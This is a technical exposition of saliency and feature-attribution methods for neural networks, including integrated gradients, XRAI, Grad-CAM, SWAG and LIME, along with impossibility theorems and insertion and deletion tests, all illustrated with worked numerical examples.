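Kapishnikov and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an artificial model of a two-pixel image with pixel values from 0 to 255. The output is 1 when both pixels equal 127. At every other point on a 20-by-20 grid, the output is a random number between 0 and 0.5, and a smooth surface connects the points. Moving either pixel away from 127 makes the output drop sharply, so both pixels matter equally at the peak.

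The surface is flat at the peak, so the plain gradient and gradient times input give both pixels 0. Integrated gradients avoids this problem, but on some of the random surfaces it gave one of the two pixels no credit. Its split depends on the random bumps between the baseline and the peak. In a real network, a different learning rate or different starting weights could change such distant bumps without changing the model's output for images close to the one being explained.

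The researchers turned this into a test called Perturbation-ε. If setting pixel i to 0 lowers the output by Δy, the test requires

attribution of pixel i ≥ ε × Δy

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. For example, if removing a pixel lowers the output by 0.6 and ε is 0.1, the pixel needs an attribution of at least 0.06. With a small ε, the test asks only that a pixel that matters should not score zero. Integrated gradients fails it even for the function min(x₁, x₂) described earlier. At the input (1, 3), setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, yet x₂ has an attribution of 0, so no positive ε is small enough.

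This is a fault only if we want to know which pixels the prediction depends on at the input itself. Integrated gradients explains how the output changes from its value at the baseline to its value at the input, so fluctuations along the path are relevant.

The sum of the two scores is much steadier than either score alone because completeness ties the sum to the outputs at the peak and the baseline, however unevenly the method divides it. Completeness applies to this sum because the two pixels make up the whole image. It does not fix the total for a region that covers only part of an image, and credit can move between that region and its surroundings just as it moves between the two pixels. For such regions, Kapishnikov and colleagues rely on examples.

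### The black beetle

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel scores 0 when the baseline is black. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a photograph of a black beetle in which the map highlights the bright background and leaves the middle of the beetle blank. A white baseline has the same problem with white objects. O'Reilly's *Explainability for Image Data* shows that the two baselines give quite different maps for a white cockatoo.

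XRAI uses both a black and a white baseline. A pixel with brightness x, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs from black by x and from white by 1 − x, so the two differences add up to 1 for every pixel. Kapishnikov and colleagues also considered random baselines, but these give a different map on every run and can add spurious patterns.

Their argument leaves out the signs of the differences, which matter because XRAI later adds up signed scores. Suppose the class score rises by w for each unit of a pixel's brightness x, at every level of brightness. The black baseline gives the pixel wx and the white one gives it w(x − 1), for a total of w(2x − 1). A black pixel gets −w, which is positive if darkness raises the class score, as it might for the beetle. But a mid-grey pixel, with x = 0.5, gets 0. In a deep network the gradients differ along the two paths, so the scores rarely cancel exactly, but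 using two baselines may still understate the importance of grey areas.

The library from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) uses 100 points along each path by default, according to O'Reilly, which means about 200 gradients per map. Often only a few of those points matter. In O'Reilly's cockatoo example, the model was already confident about 15% of the way from the black image to the photograph, but only became confident about 90% of the way when the path started from random noise. Google warns in *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* that increasing the number of points can change the attributions dramatically, so the completeness check is worth running.

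Google Cloud also lets users start from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph instead of a black image. This avoids favouring bright or dark pixels, but a blurred image is not necessarily neutral. When O'Reilly blurred a photograph of a goldfinch, the model's top prediction changed to "safety pin".

### Six overlapping segmentations

XRAI divides the photograph with an algorithm by Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, which starts with every pixel as its own region. The algorithm links neighbouring pixels and goes through the links from the smallest colour difference to the largest. It merges the two regions joined by a link if the link's colour difference is no larger than the largest difference already accepted inside each region, plus an allowance. The allowance is a constant k divided by the region's number of pixels, so it shrinks as the region grows.

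The user chooses the scale k. For a region of 100 pixels, the allowance is 0.5 when k is 50 and 12 when k is 1,200, so a larger k generally produces larger regions. Small regions can remain separate at any scale if they differ strongly from their neighbours.

To keep the map from depending on one setting, Kapishnikov and colleagues run the segmentation algorithm six times, with k set to 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200. Each run covers the whole image, so together they produce overlapping segments with a total area about six times the image's. A dog's eye may be its own segment in one run, part of the head in another and part of the whole dog in a third.

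XRAI then discards segments with fewer than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels on each side. It widens them because segment boundaries usually follow edges in the image, and the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together. Widening changes small segments a great deal. A patch of 4 by 5 pixels grows to about 14 by 15, so roughly nine-tenths of its area comes from its surroundings.

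### Adding regions one at a time

The map starts empty. In each round, XRAI computes a gain for every remaining segment:

gain = total attribution of the segment's new pixels / number of new pixels

XRAI calculates each segment's gain by averaging the scores of its pixels that are not yet in the map. It adds the segment with the highest gain and repeats until the map covers the whole image or no segments remain. Segments are ranked in the order they are added. Using an average instead of a sum prevents large segments from ranking higher merely because they contain more pixels.

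Suppose an image has eight pixels with attributions of 4, 3, −1, 0, 2, 1, 6 and −6, and the pool contains five segments. The table shows the segments' gains in each round.

| Segment | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3.5 (added) | | | |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| {3, 4} | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 (added) |
| {5, 6} | 1.5 | 1.5 (added) | | |
| {7, 8} | 0 | 0 | 0 (added) | |

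The segment {1, 2, 3} starts with the second-highest gain, 2. Once pixels 1 and 2 are in the map, the segment's only new pixel is 3, so its gain falls to −1. XRAI never adds it because the map is complete after four rounds.

In a footnote, Kapishnikov and colleagues write that the gain can also be calculated over the union of the segment and the existing map. Their published results use this version, although they write that counting only new pixels "can produce better results". With the union, the gain is the average attribution of the whole map after the addition. The first two choices in the example stay the same. In the third round, adding {1, 2, 3} gives an average of 9/5 = 1.8 and adding {7, 8} gives 10/6 = 1.67, so {1, 2, 3} goes next, followed by {3, 4} and then {7, 8}. When every remaining segment would lower the average, the union version tends to add those with few new pixels first,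 even if their scores are worse. Because the two versions can add segments in a different order, comparing XRAI results requires knowing which version produced them.

A reader can cut the ranking off at any point. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3% of the area covered one bird and the top 10% covered both. In a photograph of a leopard, XRAI built up the face first, which was enough for the network to classify the image correctly, and then added the body. The cutoff is arbitrary and easy to get wrong. For example, O'Reilly's sample code labels a map "Top 30%" but sets the cutoff at the 60th percentile, which keeps about 40%.

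XRAI's formula averages the scores in each segment, so a small segment with high scores can rank first. O'Reilly also writes that XRAI would rank the cockatoo's eye below its body even if the eye's pixels had high scores, which would be true if XRAI ranked segments by their totals. Widening a small segment can lower its average, though. If 20 pixels of an eye average 10 and their surroundings average 0, the widened segment of 210 pixels averages only 0.95.

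### When opposite scores cancel

Pixel 7 has the highest score of the eight, but XRAI adds it third because the only segment containing it also contains pixel 8. Whether this is a good result depends on where the 6 and the −6 came from.

High pixel scores may be gradient noise that integration did not remove. If the scores in a segment were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 400 of them would have a standard deviation of only 0.05. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a photograph of a balloon in which areas with many high pixel scores drop out of the XRAI map because their totals are close to zero. Averaging reduces noise less in small segments. For 25 pixels the standard deviation would be 0.2, and since XRAI picks the highest average from a large pool, a small segment can rank first by chance.

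The scores that cancel may also reflect real evidence. Suppose a cat's dark ear lies against a dog's dark fur, and the segmentation puts both in one segment. The ear is evidence for "cat" and the fur is evidence against it, so the segment scores about zero even though both parts strongly affect the prediction. "Superb" and "dreadful" cancelled in the same way within a sentence.

We can tell the two cases apart by covering each part separately. The prediction should move in opposite directions if the scores are real and barely move if they are noise. Repeating the calculation on slightly noisy copies of the photograph also helps, since random scores will tend to change sign and real ones will not. Google's service can average gradients over such copies, as SmoothGrad does.

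The overlapping segments reduce this danger. If one of the six segmentations had put pixel 7 in a segment by itself, XRAI would have added it first, with a gain of 6, and pixel 8 last. Evidence therefore disappears only if all six segmentations join the opposing parts. But all six group pixels by colour, so they are all likely to join two objects that have similar colours. Google advises against using XRAI for low-contrast images such as X-rays, and recommends integrated gradients without regions instead. It also advises against XRAI for very tall or wide images, and says that very large images may slow it down.

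When the segments follow the objects, signed totals have a clear advantage over the size of the gradient. Kapishnikov and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. A gradient map for "cat" highlights both animals, because removing the dog lowers the probability of "dog" and so raises that of "cat". Integrated gradients add up to a positive total over the cat and a negative one over the dog. In their explanation, adding the cat to an empty image raises the probability of "cat" from near 0 to 1, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6, so the dog's total should be about −0.4.

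XRAI ranks regions from most positive to most negative, so the dog comes after background that has no effect. A reader who sees only the top 20% of the area cannot tell that anything in the picture lowered the score for "cat".

The same procedure could work for text. Kapishnikov and colleagues write that XRAI suits any neural network whose inputs can be grouped into segments by similarity, although O'Reilly calls it useful only for images. In "The acting is superb but the plot is dreadful", suppose again that "superb" scores 3, "dreadful" scores −3 and the other words score 0. If the pool contains the whole sentence and its two clauses, the sentence averages 0, "The acting is superb" averages 0.75, and the other clause averages −0.6. XRAI would rank the favourable clause first and the unfavourable one last. A map of whole sentences would highlight nothing here, because the two scores cancel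 out.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces smooth, coarse maps without any segmentation. An image network represents the photograph at each layer as a stack of grids, called channels, each of which responds to some feature, such as fur. Grad-CAM uses one of the last of these layers. First it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell, and averages the gradient over each channel:

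α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂Y/∂A_ij^k

Y is the class score, A_ij^k is the value of channel k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The average α_k is the channel's weight. The map is then

max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose a channel for fur has a weight of 2 and one for water has a weight of −1. A cell with a value of 3 for fur and 1 for water scores 5. A cell with a value of 0 for fur and 4 for water scores −4, which becomes 0.

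The grid is only 14 by 14 for the network VGG16 and 7 by 7 for ResNet50 (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2021, *SWAG*). When a 7 by 7 grid is stretched over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 1,024 pixels. The map therefore looks smooth because its resolution is low, and the outline of a highlight is a poor guide to the exact position of the evidence.

Opposite values can cancel in Grad-CAM too. If a channel's gradients are positive in half the cells and equally negative in the other half, its weight is 0 and the channel contributes nothing to the map. Grad-CAM also sets cells with negative totals to 0, so evidence against a class looks the same as irrelevant background.

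Kapishnikov and colleagues compared XRAI with Grad-CAM on sample photographs. Grad-CAM tended to pick one spot, such as one eye of a spaniel, and expand it as they raised the cutoff, whereas XRAI could pick both eyes and the snout separately. In pictures with several objects, Grad-CAM often centred on the space between them. XRAI's regions fitted the objects more tightly, but this is weak evidence that the map is faithful, because XRAI's segments already follow visible edges. The two methods scored nearly the same on the paper's own removal tests.

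Grad-CAM is much faster than XRAI because it needs only one gradient. *Learn to Rank*, a 2026 paper on training a network to produce attributions directly, measured 0.010 seconds per image for Grad-CAM and 0.157 seconds for integrated gradients on the same set-up. XRAI runs integrated gradients twice, so it would take about 0.3 seconds at that rate, plus segmentation time.

### Averaging sizes instead of signed scores

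Like XRAI, SWAG (Superpixels Weighted by Average Gradients) combines pixel scores into region scores, but it needs only one forward and one backward pass. For each pixel, it takes the largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels. It then uses SLIC to divide the photograph into about 300 superpixels, each covering about 167 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph, and averages the values within each superpixel.

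Because SWAG uses absolute values, positive and negative gradients cannot cancel. If the eight numbers in the example were gradients, {7, 8} would average 6 and rank first instead of third. SWAG keeps evidence that XRAI might lose, but it also keeps noise, and it cannot distinguish the cat from the dog.

Hartley and colleagues object that XRAI's extra segmentations and widened borders take no account of how the network uses the image. They tried adding the gradient to SLIC as a further measure of distance:

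distance² = (difference in colour / w_c)² + (distance in pixels / w_s)² + (difference in gradient / w_g)²

The larger each w is, the less its term counts. Pixels now tend to join the same superpixel if they have similar gradients as well as similar colours, so a boundary can run between important and unimportant parts of a single-coloured object. On photographs of dogs, the best settings halved colour's usual influence (w_c = 20 instead of 10) and gave gradient more influence than colour (w_g = 8). Another version leaves out colour.

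If the gradients are noisy, superpixels drawn from them will group pixels that happen to have high values, and averaging will no longer remove the noise. SWAG also uses guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights. Hartley and colleagues found guided backpropagation only marginally better than ordinary gradients, so users could switch to those and lose little.

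### XRAI and LIME

XRAI runs the model on altered images, as LIME does, although it is often described as avoiding them. The points along its two paths are darkened or lightened copies of the whole photograph, so the reduction in computation is smaller than that description suggests. With 100 points per path, XRAI needs 200 forward and 200 backward passes, compared with 1,000 forward passes for LIME at its default settings. XRAI's larger advantage is that the number of passes does not depend on the number of regions. It can score hundreds of overlapping segments from the same pixel scores, while LIME needs more altered copies as the number of regions grows.

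Unlike LIME, XRAI has no random steps, so it gives the same map every time. LIME also uses a single segmentation, so if one superpixel contains both the dog's ear and its fur, LIME can't score them separately, however many perturbed copies it uses.

LIME's advantages over XRAI are that it works without gradients and measures how the model's output changes when regions are missing, though it summarizes the results with a linear model. XRAI scores a region by summing its pixel scores, and the sum may not match the effect of removing the region. If a photograph shows two birds and either one is enough for the prediction, XRAI can give both positive scores even though removing just one wouldn't change the prediction, just as removing one word wouldn't change it for the review that calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant".

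### Recent work

Researchers still use XRAI, although its original software is no longer updated. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists PAIR's repository as archived, with its last update in March 2024. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, includes XRAI among the methods for medical images and states that its regions match human perception better than pixels do. That benefit depends on the segments following the anatomy, and it is doubtful that they do in the low-contrast scans Google warns about.

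*Benchmarking Vision Transformers and CNNs for Thermal Photovoltaic Fault Detection* (2025) uses XRAI to examine a model that identifies solar panel faults, such as failed diodes and shading by vegetation, from thermal images. The paper presents maps for correctly classified images of each type of fault and compares the highlighted regions with what thermal physics would predict. This can show whether the model's correct answers look reasonable, but maps of its mistakes would be more useful for finding flaws in the model.

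Such maps may also highlight the right region for the wrong reason. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution methods may highlight whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative for the task. Brain lesions, for example, often contrast with the tissue around them, so a map that highlights a lesion may only reflect that contrast. The same could apply to a hot patch on a solar panel. XRAI seems especially prone to this, because a patch that contrasts with its surroundings is also likely to become its own segment.

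Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, use conformal prediction to choose where to cut off a ranking. This statistical technique uses a set of calibration images to control how often a result is wrong. For each calibration image, they find the highest score threshold at which the model still predicts the same class when all pixels below it are set to a baseline. For 95% confidence, they then choose a single threshold low enough to work for about 95% of the calibration images. The explanation for a new image is all the pixels that reach this threshold.

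The guarantee assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. It means only that the explanation probably contains a sufficient set of pixels. Adding more pixels to a sufficient set could still change the prediction, for example if the added pixels show a dog.

Single pixels produced scattered explanations, so Alkhatib and Lowry also tried superpixels. They keep a whole superpixel if a large enough share of its pixels reach the threshold. This is a third way to pool pixel scores, and it treats the eight-pixel example differently from XRAI and SWAG:

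| Segment | Signed average (XRAI) | Average size (SWAG) | Share of pixels scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3.5 | 3.5 | 100% |
| {3, 4} | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| {5, 6} | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0% |
| {7, 8} | 0 | 6 | 50% |

If the rule requires half the pixels to reach the threshold, {7, 8} stays in the explanation and {5, 6} does not. The rule counts each pixel only as above or below the threshold, so the −6 cannot cancel the 6. However, for the same reason, a segment with one extremely important pixel and nine unimportant ones would drop out.

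Alkhatib and Lowry tested pixels and superpixels with five attribution methods on six sets of images. At high confidence levels, the superpixel rules generally gave smaller explanations and preserved a share of predictions closer to the requested level. Standardizing each image's scores before applying the threshold gave the best results. They did not test XRAI or integrated gradients, but the same calibration could determine how far down XRAI's ranking to go, replacing an arbitrary cutoff such as the top 10% or 20% of the area.

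## What has been proved about these methods

Researchers have worked out exactly what LIME computes for simple models, and the result is closely related to XRAI's region scores. Other theorems show which questions about a model cannot be answered from attributions.

### The limit of LIME on text

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, studied the default settings of the lime package, without the step that limits the explanation to K words. To make each altered copy of a text with d distinct words, lime picks how many words to delete, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, and then picks the words at random. They proved that as the number of copies grows, the coefficients approach a fixed list of numbers, β. The only condition on the model is that its output is bounded, as a probability is.

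The theorem also gives a number of copies n that is enough to bring the coefficients within ε of β with probability 1 − η. For a probability, and leaving out a constant, it is

n = d⁹ × e^(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

where ν is the kernel's width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 10⁶⁹, so the guarantee has no practical use. In the experiments, however, the default 5,000 copies came close to β.

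The limit is linear in the model, so if a model is the sum of two others, its coefficients are the sums of theirs. β for a complicated rule can therefore be worked out from simpler parts. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains all of p particular words and 0 otherwise. If p is 1, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and every other word gets 0. For larger p, with a wide kernel and a long text, each of the p words gets about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) and the other words get close to 0. That is about 0.5 each when p is 2 and 0.3 each when p is 3.

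Mardaoui and Garreau's example is a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". Writing 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the model is

f = food + about × everything − food × about × everything

"Food" therefore gets about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the other two words get about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. If a review contains all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, so occlusion would score them all 0. LIME gives them nonzero scores because it deletes several words at once. In 100 runs on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the coefficients matched the exact formula.

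The other case is a linear model that reads TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in other texts. If word j has weight λ_j and TF-IDF value φ_j, its coefficient is

β_j ≈ 1.36 × λ_j × φ_j

This is gradient times input, multiplied by a constant that does not affect the ranking. The constant is above 1 because the software rescales each text's TF-IDF vector to length 1, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. The derivation assumes a wide kernel and a text that no single word dominates.

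So LIME picks out the right words for these two kinds of model. For other models, even the sign of a coefficient may depend on LIME's settings. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change in width reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients for a random forest trained on credit records.

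### Image regions and summed gradients

*What does LIME really see in images?* gives the limit for images, where LIME keeps each superpixel with probability one half. With a very wide kernel, a superpixel's coefficient is the model's average output when the superpixel is present minus its average output when the superpixel is absent. This is the same calculation that gave −0.45 for "not" in "not good".

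Suppose a model outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise, and absent superpixels are replaced with black. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape extends over p superpixels, the output is 1 only when all p are present. When one of them is present, the other p − 1 are all present with probability 1/2^(p−1), so each of the p gets that coefficient.

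The coefficient is 0.5 when the shape spans two superpixels but only about 0.002 when it spans ten, even though covering any one of the ten changes the output from 1 to 0. About one in 1,000 copies would contain the whole shape, so LIME would probably miss it. This is a strong argument for large units. The boundaries also matter a lot, because if just a corner of the shape falls in a second superpixel, the first one's score halves and the second gets an equal score.

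The link to integrated gradients is easiest to see in a linear model, f(x) = Σ_u λ_u x_u, where x_u is the value of pixel u. In LIME's copies, pixel u keeps its original value ξ_u if its superpixel is present and takes a replacement value r_u if not. Let z_j be 1 if superpixel j is present and 0 if it is absent. The output for a copy is then

f(r) + Σ_j z_j a_j, with a_j = Σ_(u in j) λ_u (ξ_u − r_u)

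This is linear in the z_j, so LIME's surrogate model fits it exactly with any kernel, and the coefficient of superpixel j is a_j. If integrated gradients uses the replacement image r as the baseline, the gradient with respect to pixel u is λ_u everywhere along the path, so pixel u gets λ_u(ξ_u − r_u). These values sum to a_j over the pixels of superpixel j, so the two methods give identical region scores.

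We can approximate a deep network between the photograph and the replacement image by a linear function whose weights are the average gradients along the path. LIME's coefficients should then resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. *What does LIME really see in images?* tests this on 1,000 images per network by comparing each method's five highest-scoring superpixels, using the same overlap measure as the GLIME tests.

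| Network | Layers | Images | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 1 | CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) | 0.99 |
| VGG-style network | 12 | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | 88 | ImageNet contest photographs | 0.43 |
| InceptionV3 | 159 | ImageNet contest photographs | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means the methods typically share two or three of their top five superpixels, whereas picking five of 60 at random would give an overlap of about 0.05. Some of the disagreement may come from LIME's random copies rather than a real difference between the methods. The link does not hold for a random forest, whose output changes in steps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients scores every region 0, while LIME still works.

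### How far LIME and XRAI differ

XRAI also sums integrated gradients over regions, but it divides the sum by the number of new pixels. For a linear model, with the same baseline and separate regions, LIME's score is therefore XRAI's score multiplied by the region's area. Suppose one region has 2,000 pixels whose attributions add up to 4, and another has 200 pixels whose attributions add up to 1. LIME scores them 4 and 1, but XRAI scores them 0.002 and 0.005, which reverses their order. LIME's order shows which region would change the output most if it were missing, while XRAI's helps a reader find as much of the evidence as possible in a small area.

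If all regions had the same area, the two rankings would agree. SLIC produces superpixels of roughly equal size, so dividing by area would change their ranking little. The regions in XRAI's pool range from small patches to whole objects, so dividing by area has a large effect.

XRAI and LIME also use different baselines. For a linear model, XRAI's black and white baselines together rank pixels as a single mid-grey baseline would. The lime package, by default, replaces each superpixel with its own average colour. If the model's weights are the same throughout a superpixel, its pixels' differences from that average cancel out, and the superpixel gets a LIME score of 0 even if XRAI ranks it first.

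Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved a more general result about when methods agree. It covers methods that satisfy completeness, are linear in the model, give 0 to any feature that never affects the output, and change only gradually when the model changes. For a smooth model with inputs between 0 and 1, every such method gives

gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder

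The size of the remainder is at most LdM/2, where d is the number of input values, M is the model's greatest curvature and L measures how strongly the attributions respond to changes in the model. A linear model has no curvature, so all these methods agree on it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the bound allows large disagreements even when the curvature is slight.

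### What attributions cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity can be no better than guessing for some common questions. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

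Two models with a single input x illustrate this, with the baseline at x = 0 and the actual input at x = 1. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. Anyone who predicts the direction of this change from the attribution alone must give the same answer for both models, and will be wrong about one of them.

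The theorem considers any two ways the output might respond to a feature within a distance δ of the input, and any rule for deciding between them from the attributions. Specificity is the rule's worst-case probability of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already reaches 1. The theorem assumes that the baseline is more than δ away from the input and that the class of models includes functions like A and B. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

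Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three questions:

- Does a small change in this feature change the output?
- Would raising the feature or lowering it do more to increase the output? A rejected loan applicant might ask this about income.
- Does the model respond to a feature that it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

The theorem does not cover how much the output differs between the input and the baseline, which completeness does answer. It also does not apply to the plain gradient, which answers the first question perfectly if the change is small enough. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable properties. The theorem does not show this, since integrated gradients has both of the properties it assumes. It limits what users can infer from methods that have both.

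Summing over regions does not avoid the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for groups of features, in which two models behave differently near the input but have the same attribution for every feature. If each pixel has the same score under both models, any sums, averages or rankings computed from those scores are also the same. The segmentation is the same too, because it depends only on the photograph. XRAI's use of two baselines makes no difference, since the theorem allows an average over several.

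Bilodeau and colleagues exclude LIME from their theorem because it does not generally satisfy completeness and linearity. However, their proof uses only models that are sums of one function per feature. The output of such a model is linear in LIME's on-off variables, as in the derivation above, so LIME's region scores again equal summed integrated gradients. Image LIME therefore fails on the same pairs of models if the replacement colour is far enough from the original. The theorem does not apply to the question of whether deleting a word would change the output, because it needs features with more than a few possible values and a word is only present or absent.

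The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical cases. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they proved that under mild conditions the attribution has the wrong sign for the local slope more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked the methods' answers by changing one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better on images. The image tests changed single pixels, which rarely have much effect alone, so the results are weak evidence about regions.

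### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a model responds to p features, they change all p at random by up to δ, run the model n times and check whether the output ever rises. Suppose the output changes by at most L times the largest change in any feature. This procedure never reports an effect that isn't there, and it detects a rise of at least ε with probability

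1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))^p)^n

If L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, then 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4. For one feature, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. For ten features, a 90% chance takes about 22,000 runs. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no procedure can do much better in the worst case, so checking every combination of changes to a superpixel of several hundred pixels is infeasible.

Treating the superpixel as one unit makes the problem manageable again. If all its pixels fade towards grey together, only one number varies, and five runs are enough. However, the result covers only fading, not other changes to the same pixels, such as a new texture. Occlusion is the simplest version of this approach, using one run and one large change.

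### Theorems about groups

Larger units also reduce the number of masked copies that a method needs. According to *The Query Channel* (2026), finding the k units that matter among d takes more than

(k/C) × log₂(d/k)

runs of the model, where C is the most information that one run can provide. Suppose an object fills five of 60 superpixels in a photograph of 50,176 pixels. It then covers about 4,180 pixels. The ratio d/k is 12 either way, but k is more than 800 times larger for pixels, and so is the minimum number of runs. If only five scattered pixels mattered, superpixels would save far less.

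Groups can also capture interactions. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks with built-in explanations that add up contributions from parts of the input. The error is how far these contributions differ from the true effect of restoring each possible set of features. When each part is a single feature, some simple functions built from products have an unavoidable error, which grew exponentially with the number of features in the paper's calculations. With groups of features, any polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups to bring the error to zero.

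The exact formula given earlier for "not good" is a small example, with one group for each word and one for the pair. These groups overlap, but LIME's segmentation puts each word in only one unit. The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist but not that anyone can find them, and a deep network may need far more groups than a person could read.

Scoring a phrase as one unit hides how its words contribute. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends the Owen value when the scores of both the phrase and its words matter. This method from game theory first divides the credit between groups, then divides each group's share among its members. The phrase "not good" gets −0.4, made up of −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". The small positive score for "good" is less likely to mislead because it appears alongside the phrase's clearly negative total.

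For prompts, *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) measures how much information a group of tokens provides about the output, given the rest of the prompt. The group's score equals the sum of what each token adds when the tokens are added one at a time, in any fixed order. If two passages state the same fact, the second adds nothing after the first, but the pair still gets full credit. No token can add a negative amount, so opposing evidence cannot cancel as "superb" and "dreadful" did. However, the score does not show which output the evidence favors.

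*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives another reason to group features. When two features are strongly correlated, retraining a model can reverse which one it relies on more. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and order every pair, all at the same time. Averaging importance over many retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves correlated features tied. Neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, so one score for a patch may be as much detail as a stable ranking can support. However, the theorem is about a feature's overall importance to a model, and a saliency map of one fixed network doesn't have to stay the same after retraining.

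### The choices behind each map

Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by five mathematical choices, each of which answers a question about what the scores mean.

| Choice | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated gradients |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input? | Integrated gradients |
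| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network? | DeepLIFT |

XRAI takes its reference and path from integrated gradients. LIME's main choice is the perturbation distribution, but it also needs a replacement for whatever it removes, which serves as a reference. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report those assumptions with every map. For region methods, segmentation belongs on the list as a sixth choice, since moving one boundary can halve a superpixel's score.

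### From theorems to trained networks

The limit theorems describe LIME's coefficients for any bounded model, but they give those coefficients a simple meaning only for linear models and rules like the one about "food". They cannot show how close a trained network is to a linear model or such a rule near a particular photograph or review, so users have to check the surrogate's fit separately for each input.

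The impossibility theorem proves that misleading networks exist within a rich class, but not that training on real data produces them. A user could rule them out by knowing more about the network, such as how sharply its output can bend between the baseline and the input, but this is hard to establish for a large network. The guarantee for direct queries similarly depends on L. If the true L is larger than the user assumes, the queries may miss a narrow range of inputs where the output changes.

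The theorems about removing or replacing features also don't establish whether the model's outputs for altered inputs help explain its original prediction. For example, the output for a half-greyed photograph may reveal more about how the network handles grey patches than about how it classified the original.

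## Tests that remove or restore parts of the input

If the highlighted parts of an input drove a prediction, removing them should lower the model's output, and putting them back into a blank input should restore it. Many comparisons of saliency maps use such tests because they require only the map and the model, not human judgments about where the evidence should be. Sarpong and Commey count these tests as one of several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Another is completeness, which integrated gradients always satisfies, even when it divides the credit between pixels badly. Removal tests are more informative because any method can fail them.

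### Insertion and deletion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the two standard tests for images. Deletion removes pixels in order of their saliency scores, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Each test's score is the area under the resulting probability curve, so a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion.

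Suppose a photograph of a goldfinch has four regions of equal size, and a saliency map ranks them in the order bird, branch, grass, sky. The table shows the probability of "goldfinch" after each step, and the average of these probabilities approximates the area under the probability curve.

| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.26 |
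| Insertion | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

If both tests use the same filling, restoring regions from the top of the ranking produces the same pictures as removing them from the bottom. The insertion score of 0.66 is therefore also the deletion score of the reversed ranking. A random ranking would score the same on both tests on average, so the gap between the insertion and deletion scores, here 0.40, measures how much the order matters.

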